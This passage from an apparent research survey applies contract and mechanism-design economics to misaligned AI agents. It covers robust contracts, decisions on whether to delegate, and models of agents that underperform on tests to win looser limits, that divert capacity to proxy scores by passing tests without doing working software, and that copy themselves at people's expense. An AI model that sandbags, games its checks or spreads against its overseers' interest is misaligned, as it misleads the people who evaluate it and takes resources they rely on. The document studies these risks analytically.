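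Under Carroll's formula, the best bonus is about 35. The firm then expects to gain about 18 from a serious search, so it will switch only to a method that finds a house at least 52% of the time. This guarantees the buyer about 33. If the firm has no tricks, the buyer keeps about 52 instead of 70.

The guarantee covers unknown shortcuts but not the accidents that worry writers on AI risk. Carroll's principal pays for the actual output, so the contract gives no protection against a firm that bribes the surveyor. The model also assumes that output can't fall below zero, but a catastrophic action could leave the principal much worse off than no output would. Carroll notes that the model does not suit an agent that could gain a lot from a bad action, such as stealing all the output. In this version of the house search, no contract guarantees the buyer anything if an unknown action might be worth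 70 or more to the firm, apart from what the buyer pays it.

Later work has strengthened the case for linear contracts. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that drawing the agent's share at random improves the principal's guarantee, sometimes by an arbitrarily large factor. The principal does not have to commit to the draw in advance. The method helps only if the draw cannot affect which actions are available, which is plausible for a model whose training is over. As in Carroll's original model, offering the agent a menu of contracts does not improve the guarantee. Dütting and colleagues add that linear contracts are easier to learn by trial and error, because paying slightly too large a share costs only slightly too much. However, when the principal knows all the actions, the best contract can earn it far more than a linear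 one.

Another way to relax the standard model is to let the two sides disagree about how the world works. Suppose the house-search firm believes that, after a serious search, a seller will accept its first offer half the time. In fact, the seller accepts one time in ten, and never if the firm idles. A bonus of 20 for an accepted first offer is enough to make the firm search, because it expects to receive 10, which covers the cost of searching. On average, the buyer pays 2 and the firm loses 8.

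In *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch*, Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026) simulated tasks with several steps. They found that when the agent had a mistaken model of its environment, the principal promised more, paid less and ended up better off than when both sides shared the correct model.

The principal can exploit the agent's mistakes only if it knows what they are. Yılmaz and colleagues gave the principal a list of about 300 models the agent might have and let it narrow the list by watching the agent's actions. This worked if the list included the agent's actual model and each episode had enough steps. If the list left that model out, the principal's estimate did not settle, and even small errors could cause significant losses. The method has no theoretical guarantees yet. It also assumes that the principal sees the agent's actions and understands the world correctly,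 whereas people often delegate to an AI system because it knows more than they do.

### Deciding whether to delegate at all

The contracts above work only if the agent responds to payment. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* uses no contract. In it, the principal only decides whether to delegate a decision, weighing the agent's values, the accuracy of its beliefs, and its reach, meaning the options available to it.

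In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she always opens it, she gains 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the values before choosing, but opening the box is worth either 4 more or 3 less to him than to her. His choices would earn Alice about 1.92 on average, so his better information does not quite make up for his different values.

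An agent's reach, meaning the options available to it, can matter more than its beliefs or values. In another example, Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice but can also open two boxes that she can't, with average contents of 2.5 and 5. If each available box is equally likely to come up, delegating to Bob raises Alice's average gain from 0.67 to 1.9. Greater reach could equally expose her to worse options.

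The paper's example of a misaligned agent worth paying is less convincing. The paper concludes that Alice should pay a cautious Bob $50 to choose for her, but by its own figures his choices earn her at most about $23 on average.

According to the paper's main theorem, a principal who is willing to hand over every possible decision would have to agree with the agent's ranking of the options once she learned its beliefs and values. This is close to perfect alignment, so the paper recommends deciding case by case what to delegate. It concedes that real AI systems rarely behave like the ideally rational agents it assumes, but argues that broad delegation would be even harder to justify with an opaque system.

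Whether delegation is worthwhile also depends on the available controls, which this account leaves out. In the spending example, the company could ignore the agent and spend $150 on every order, for an average loss of 833. An uncontrolled agent that overspends by $10 or $40 would do slightly worse, with an average loss of 850. A spending limit of $171 would reduce the agent's average loss to 468, so the company should delegate.

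### Would a real model respond to the mechanism?

Bergemann and colleagues add the designer's reward to the agent's existing objective and assume the agent maximises the total. In the experiments described earlier, some models followed an explicit payoff rule closely, but promised outcomes did not improve their work. This again favours limits, which software can enforce, over penalties.

Training rewards fit the theory badly because they change the agent's bias, b, instead of outweighing it. The theory has no equation for how b responds to training, which is what a developer most needs to know.

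Feigned weakness may require less strategic reasoning than the theory suggests. Bergemann and colleagues point out that selection can produce the same pattern without any. If developers retrain or remove the models they catch misbehaving, those that misbehave only when nobody is checking will survive.

Free and unlimited rewards make the theory very powerful, perhaps too powerful. Suppose two AI agents must both approve a payment if it is sound and both reject it otherwise, but each prefers to approve. Half of all payments are sound. When a payment is sound, both agents see a good sign. When it is unsound, one agent, chosen at random, sees a bad sign and the other sees a good one. An agent that sees a good sign should think there is a two-thirds chance that the other saw one too, and an agent that sees a bad sign should be certain that the other saw a good one.

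The designer can reward each agent according to how well its report predicts the other's. Honest reports earn more on average, and the designer can scale up the difference until it outweighs anything else the agents want. A second part of the reward cancels their preference for approving. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, with two or more agents, this method can produce any feasible behaviour if different types hold different beliefs about one another. But the designer has to know exactly what each type believes, and if those beliefs are nearly the same, the rewards must be enormous. They present the result as a benchmark, not a practical scheme.

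### Does the agent need real preferences?

Bergemann and colleagues argue that the theory can apply to a language model even if the model doesn't want anything. They say its preferences can be read literally, as whatever training has reinforced, or more loosely, as a compact description of coherent behaviour, just as an economist can describe a shopper's choices without knowing how the brain makes them. Bergemann and colleagues also expect AI systems to become more coherent, because incoherent ones would be less useful and easier to exploit in markets.

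The looser reading is reasonable as a description, despite mixed evidence on how coherently models choose. But a mechanism designer also has to predict what an agent will do under rewards it has never faced, so the agent's preferences must stay the same when the rewards change. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that a model's measured preferences can depend on the prompt, and suggest reading their results as holding for a given prompt. However, telling a model about a new mechanism changes its prompt, and could change the preferences the mechanism was built around.

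### Commitment, priors and predictions

The theory assumes that the designer can commit to a mechanism. In the spending example, the company has no reason to change its limits after seeing the test results. If abler agents are less biased, it has already set the limits it would choose at that point. If they are more biased, able agents perform like weak ones on the test, so the company learns nothing that would change the common limit. Commitment becomes a problem over time, because after a few months of orders the company may have worked out the agent's bias and want to tighten its limit. An agent that expected this would have reason to spend carefully at first. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that their model is static and that a real designer might revise the mechanism in response to the agent's past actions. They leave this to future work, along with agents that cannot tell a test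 from real use.

The designer also needs a prior, a probability for each type of agent. The theory cannot supply one, and for a new kind of AI system there may be little to base it on. Some errors have a small effect. Setting the limit at $160 instead of $171 would raise the company's loss from 468 to 507, and setting it at $180 would raise the loss to 490. An error about how bias varies with ability is worse. Suppose the company sets limits of $160 for weak agents and $190 for able ones because it believes that abler agents are less biased, when in fact they are more biased. Its average loss is then 642, slightly more than with no limits. Whether testing helps or does harm therefore depends on the prior.

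Bergemann and colleagues call their examples deliberately stylised and report no experiments. Some of their results would be hard to test, because almost any behaviour fits some set of preferences. A model that ignores a reward might have a stronger preference for something else. To test the theory, a researcher would have to measure a model's preferences in one setting and use them to predict its behaviour in another.

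The account of feigned weakness can be tested, because it predicts that an agent will underperform only when a lower score brings looser limits or some other advantage. The paper cites experiments from 2024 in which models underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions or the removal of a capability. A fuller test would give one model the same problems under two rules, one that gives low scorers more freedom and one that gives them less. If its scores were equally low under both, the model would be failing for some other reason, and changing the rule would not reveal any hidden ability.

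## Do competitive markets limit the damage from misaligned agents?

Competition can restrain misaligned agents if they care about profit and buyers can tell good agents from bad ones. The restraint weakens when misbehaviour puts the whole economy at risk, and it can fail completely when the agents that serve people worst also multiply fastest. The evidence comes from theoretical models and one simulation, not from real markets.

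### Why one principal and one agent are not enough

In the house search, the buyer treated the cost of a search as fixed. This is reasonable for a single buyer, but if AI agents across the economy neglect their work, wages and prices change, which changes what each agent gains from neglect. Hadfield and Koh warn that this process can magnify even slight differences between human and AI behaviour.

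An agent can also harm firms that never hired it, for example by breaking into a system they all use. Economists call such harm an externality because it falls on people outside the contract. A contract between one principal and one agent gives neither of them a reason to avoid this harm.

### Two opposing forces

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, by Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, includes both effects. The model has many small, identical firms. Each gives an AI agent an amount A of computing capacity, which the agent divides between useful work, a, and an unauthorised task, b. The unauthorised task raises a proxy score. For example, an agent might pass tests without writing software that works. The firm's owner then hires workers to complete production.

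Finally, a loss may strike every firm at once. Its probability depends on X, the total capacity that all agents divert:

q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

A higher ξ makes the loss more sensitive to diversion. If the loss occurs, people keep only a fraction ρ of their income, so the share they expect to keep is

m = 1 − (1 − ρ)q

The agent values both its firm's profit and the proxy score, and maximises

m × profit + ψ × log(1 + b/b₀)

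Here ψ is the weight on the proxy score, and b₀ determines how quickly further diversion stops paying. The owner knows what the agent values but cannot change it or control how the agent uses the capacity. The agent diverts capacity until the last unit is worth the same in either use:

m × R = ψ/(b₀ + b)

R is the profit that one more unit of useful capacity would add.

The first force restrains diversion by raising R. When useful capacity becomes scarce, each remaining unit adds more profit. Firms also want fewer workers, so wages fall, which makes useful work even more profitable. With the parameters of Pinter's main example, halving useful capacity at one firm raises R there by 59%. Halving it at every firm lowers wages by 13% and raises R by 74%.

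The second force encourages diversion by lowering m. More diversion makes the common loss more likely, so the agent expects to gain less from useful work. The proxy score keeps its full value, because an agent can pass a test today even if the software earns nothing later.

Both forces depend on what the agent values. If the common loss reduced the proxy score and profit by the same proportion, the second force would disappear. An agent that did not value profit would divert everything, however wages changed. Pinter also assumes that the agent knows its firm's revenue and labour costs, which a real coding agent may never see.

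### One economy, two possible outcomes

In Pinter's main example, each firm has one unit of capacity, output is a^0.2, and a common loss destroys 99% of income. With ψ = 0.023, b₀ = 0.1 and ξ = 5, the agent's condition becomes

(0.01 + 0.99e^(−5b)) × 0.2/(1 − b)^0.8 = 0.023/(0.1 + b)

Three levels of diversion satisfy it.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 35% | 87% |
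| Chance of a common loss | 14% | 83% | 99% |
| Extra profit from useful work, before any loss (R) | 0.205 | 0.284 | 1.048 |
| The same, allowing for the loss (m × R) | 0.176 | 0.051 | 0.024 |
| Income people can expect to keep | 0.855 | 0.164 | 0.015 |

At the high level of diversion, useful work is about five times as profitable as at the low level, which creates a strong market incentive against diversion. But people expect to keep only about 2% of what they produce, so agents still favor the proxy task. The middle level is unstable because if agents expect slightly more or less diversion, their responses move the economy towards one of the other two levels. The model does not determine which one. Without the common loss, there would be only one outcome, with about 1.4% of capacity diverted.

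Small changes in the agents' aims can therefore have large effects. As ψ rises from 0.023 to about 0.027, diversion in the low outcome climbs to about 15%. Beyond that point the low outcome no longer exists, and diversion jumps to about 90%. Lowering ψ back to 0.027 may not reverse the jump, because the high outcome remains possible until ψ falls below about 0.017. If ψ is 0.02 or less, agents may divert nothing, even though their aims are still misaligned.

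### Would the market build too much AI?

Firms in the model install capacity until one more unit costs as much as the dividends it would bring, and each firm ignores its effect on the others. When they all expand, wages rise, useful work becomes less profitable, and agents divert more of their capacity. The common loss also becomes more likely, which encourages further diversion and directly threatens people's income. Pinter proves that firms will install too much capacity if agents divert something and the feedback from risk is not too strong. In one example, firms choose a capacity of 1 when about 0.86 would be best for people.

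This result can reverse when there are two sectors. Suppose people want software and devices together, and device makers install more AI. Software becomes scarce relative to devices, so its price rises and software agents have more reason to do useful work. In Pinter's example, software agents divert 61% of their capacity and device agents 0.25%. Each extra unit of device capacity lowers total diversion by about 0.02 units, while each extra unit of software capacity raises it by about 0.63. The market builds too little device capacity, and a small tax on it would make people worse off. A small tax on software capacity, or on both kinds equally, would make them better off.

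Pinter tested 27 combinations of the agents' proxy weights. A small expansion of device capacity helped people in 25 of them, although it reduced total diversion in only 14. The benefit disappears if people can easily substitute devices for software, because a shortage of software then does less to raise its price.

More checking does not always help either. An owner who alone pays for hidden tests that lower ψ gets more useful work. If all owners do so, production and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and undoes part of the improvement. Owners would buy slightly too much checking if they faced no shared risk. When they do face one, checking also protects other firms, and this benefit may or may not outweigh the effect on wages. In the model, moving a little money from new capacity to checking is a better policy because it reduces diversion and the shared risk without sacrificing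 useful output.

More competition is not always safer, either. A single provider running the agents of many firms would take into account that diversion endangers all its clients, but also that it lowers their wage bills, which makes diversion more attractive. Pinter finds that either effect can be stronger.

### Parameter values from language models

To see which outcome is plausible today, Pinter asked four language models, three times each, for estimates about 10,000 hypothetical software firms over one year. The estimates covered how much capacity agents would divert if there were no common risk, how likely a common loss would be if agents diverted 10% of capacity, and how much income would survive that loss. Each of the 12 sets of central estimates gave a single outcome, with 1% to 6.6% of capacity diverted and a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a common loss.

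This is weak evidence that the economy is safe. The low diversion is mostly an input that the models supplied, and 12 answers from four models are far from 12 independent observations. The exercise does show that, on these estimates, the common risk adds little to diversion, at most 0.13 percentage points. Two of the models' more pessimistic scenarios had loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%. Pinter also found a combination of values within one answer's stated ranges that allowed three outcomes. Data on how real agents divide their computing time would be much more informative.

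### When competition selects the agents

Pinter's agents keep the same aims whatever happens in the market. Competition may also change which agents exist, as Ely and Szentes (2024) assume in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, machines make consumer goods and copies of themselves, and each copy inherits its parent's software. A well-designed machine makes exactly one copy to replace itself and uses the rest of its output for people. Occasionally a copying error produces a machine that makes slightly more than one copy.

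Prices can contain misaligned machines if buyers can read their software perfectly. Buyers pay nothing for machines that copy themselves too much, so owners have no reason to give those machines the electricity they need to spread. If buyers cannot tell machines apart, the faster copiers take over. In the only stable outcome, machines make only more machines and people consume nothing, even though people still control the electricity.

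Suppose buyers can estimate how many copies a machine made to within 0.1, and large errors are rarer than small ones. A normal machine makes one copy, so its estimates fall between 0.9 and 1.1, and buyers destroy the copies of any machine with a higher estimate. If the chance of an error falls steadily with its size, reaching zero at 0.1, a machine that makes 1.05 copies is caught 12.5% of the time, and its line shrinks. A machine that makes 1.01 copies is caught only 0.5% of the time, so its line grows by about 0.5% per generation, or about 140-fold in 1,000 generations. Ely and Szentes prove that some sufficiently small amount of extra copying will always spread like this, however precise the estimates are.

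The theorem describes where the economy ends up but not how long it takes to get there. In this example, making the estimates ten times more precise would slow the fastest-spreading machine a hundredfold. The proof also requires errors to become gradually rarer as they get larger. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would have a 5% chance of catching the machine that makes 1.01 copies, which would be enough to stop it. Nobody in the economic model can correct the software, whereas a real developer can retrain an AI model or decline to copy it. Selection by developers may be closer to breeding livestock than to evolution in the wild, at least while developers remain in control.

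### Can aligned agents police one another?

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) removes human control and asks whether agents could keep one another aligned. In the model, half the agents grow barley and half grow hops, and they must trade to make beer. Each agent then decides how much beer to give to people and how much to invest in more farms. An agent that gives away half its beer has half as much to invest as one that keeps it all, so selfish agents spread faster.

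Agents might counter this by refusing to trade with selfish partners, or with partners who would trade with anyone. These enforcers can drive out a few selfish agents, but giving beer away still puts them at a disadvantage. If they give away half, they expand faster only while selfish agents make up less than a third of the population. Chassang shows that selfish agents therefore win in the long run if new ones keep appearing. In a population of ten where changes between the two types are rare and equally likely in both directions, everyone would be an enforcer only about 0.2% of the time.

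A more pragmatic enforcer shares and refuses trades only when enforcers are a large enough majority. It gives up less when it is losing. In the simplest version of the theory, the population is fully aligned at least half the time.

Chassang also ran a simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna made the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds. Each farm followed a short written constitution, which other farms could read before trading. The table gives averages over ten runs.

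| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to people | Total beer given to people | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares with people | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Also refuses selfish partners | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuses partners who are not selective | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

The pragmatic constitution did best, but sharing declined under all four. Selection explains only part of the decline. In each round, every farm had a one-in-four chance that one of its constitution's slots, apparently ten in all, would be rewritten from scratch. At that rate, only about 8% of lineages would keep the original sharing rule for 100 rounds, even with no competition. The differences between constitutions are better evidence than the decline itself, because all the farms faced the same rewriting. They suggest that agents can slow the loss of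 alignment if they can see each other's principles. Real companies, however, may be unable to prove which principles their agents follow without revealing trade secrets.

### Can selection favour alignment?

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a case in which helping people also helps an AI system spread. Systems that share software and infrastructure may fail together, and people may then choose to restore the ones that served them well.

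Suppose that in a normal generation a selfish system makes three copies and an aligned one makes two. One generation in five brings a shared failure, after which people restore every aligned system but only a tenth of the selfish ones. Over many generations, the selfish line multiplies by an average of

3^0.8 × 0.1^0.2 ≈ 1.52

per generation, and the aligned line by

2^0.8 × 1^0.2 ≈ 1.74

The aligned line grows faster in the long run, although it usually makes fewer copies. A line about half aligned would grow even faster, at about 1.85, so selection does not necessarily favour complete alignment.

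The aligned systems' advantage depends on systems needing people's help to recover from failures. If 60% of selfish systems could recover alone, their line would grow by a factor of about 2.17 and overtake the aligned one. People must also be able to recognise which systems helped them, and be willing to pay for checking. Lo and Zhao point out that everyone benefits from this checking, so each person has a reason to leave it to others. Even if selection preserves some alignment, it may not preserve enough for people to survive.

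*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) finds that a user who consults several AI agents that are misaligned in different ways can benefit from the competition between them.

### Do losses grow in proportion to activity?

Robin Hanson expected agency losses to grow roughly in proportion to activity, but in market models the expected damage can grow faster. Suppose Pinter's economy doubled, with twice as many firms, workers and agents. If the agents were no more capable and behaved as before, total diversion would double. The chance of a common loss would also roughly double, as long as that chance was small, and there would be twice as much output to lose, so the expected damage would roughly quadruple.

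Giving the same agents more capacity can have a larger effect. In the example with three outcomes, 10% more capacity nearly doubles the amount diverted in the low outcome, and 20% more eliminates that outcome. Pinter chose those parameters to show that several outcomes were possible, but extra capacity also has a large effect under the reassuring estimates from language models. In one set from Claude, agents divert about 2% of their capacity. Pinter's equations imply that if their capacity grew by 10%, with the workforce unchanged, they would divert nearly half of the addition, more than tripling the total amount diverted. This happens because useful work earns less as capacity grows, while the proxy task remains almost as rewarding as before. The risk of a common loss contributes almost nothing to the increase.

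If selection can change agents' aims, losses can grow even when activity does not. Farms in Chassang's first simulation traded successfully 99% of the time, but the share of beer they gave to people fell from an intended half to about 6%. The machines in Ely and Szentes's model also withhold resources from people, and they use them to make more machines like themselves. Carlier and Davidson said ordinary agency models leave out a similar possibility, that an agent turns its rents into influence.
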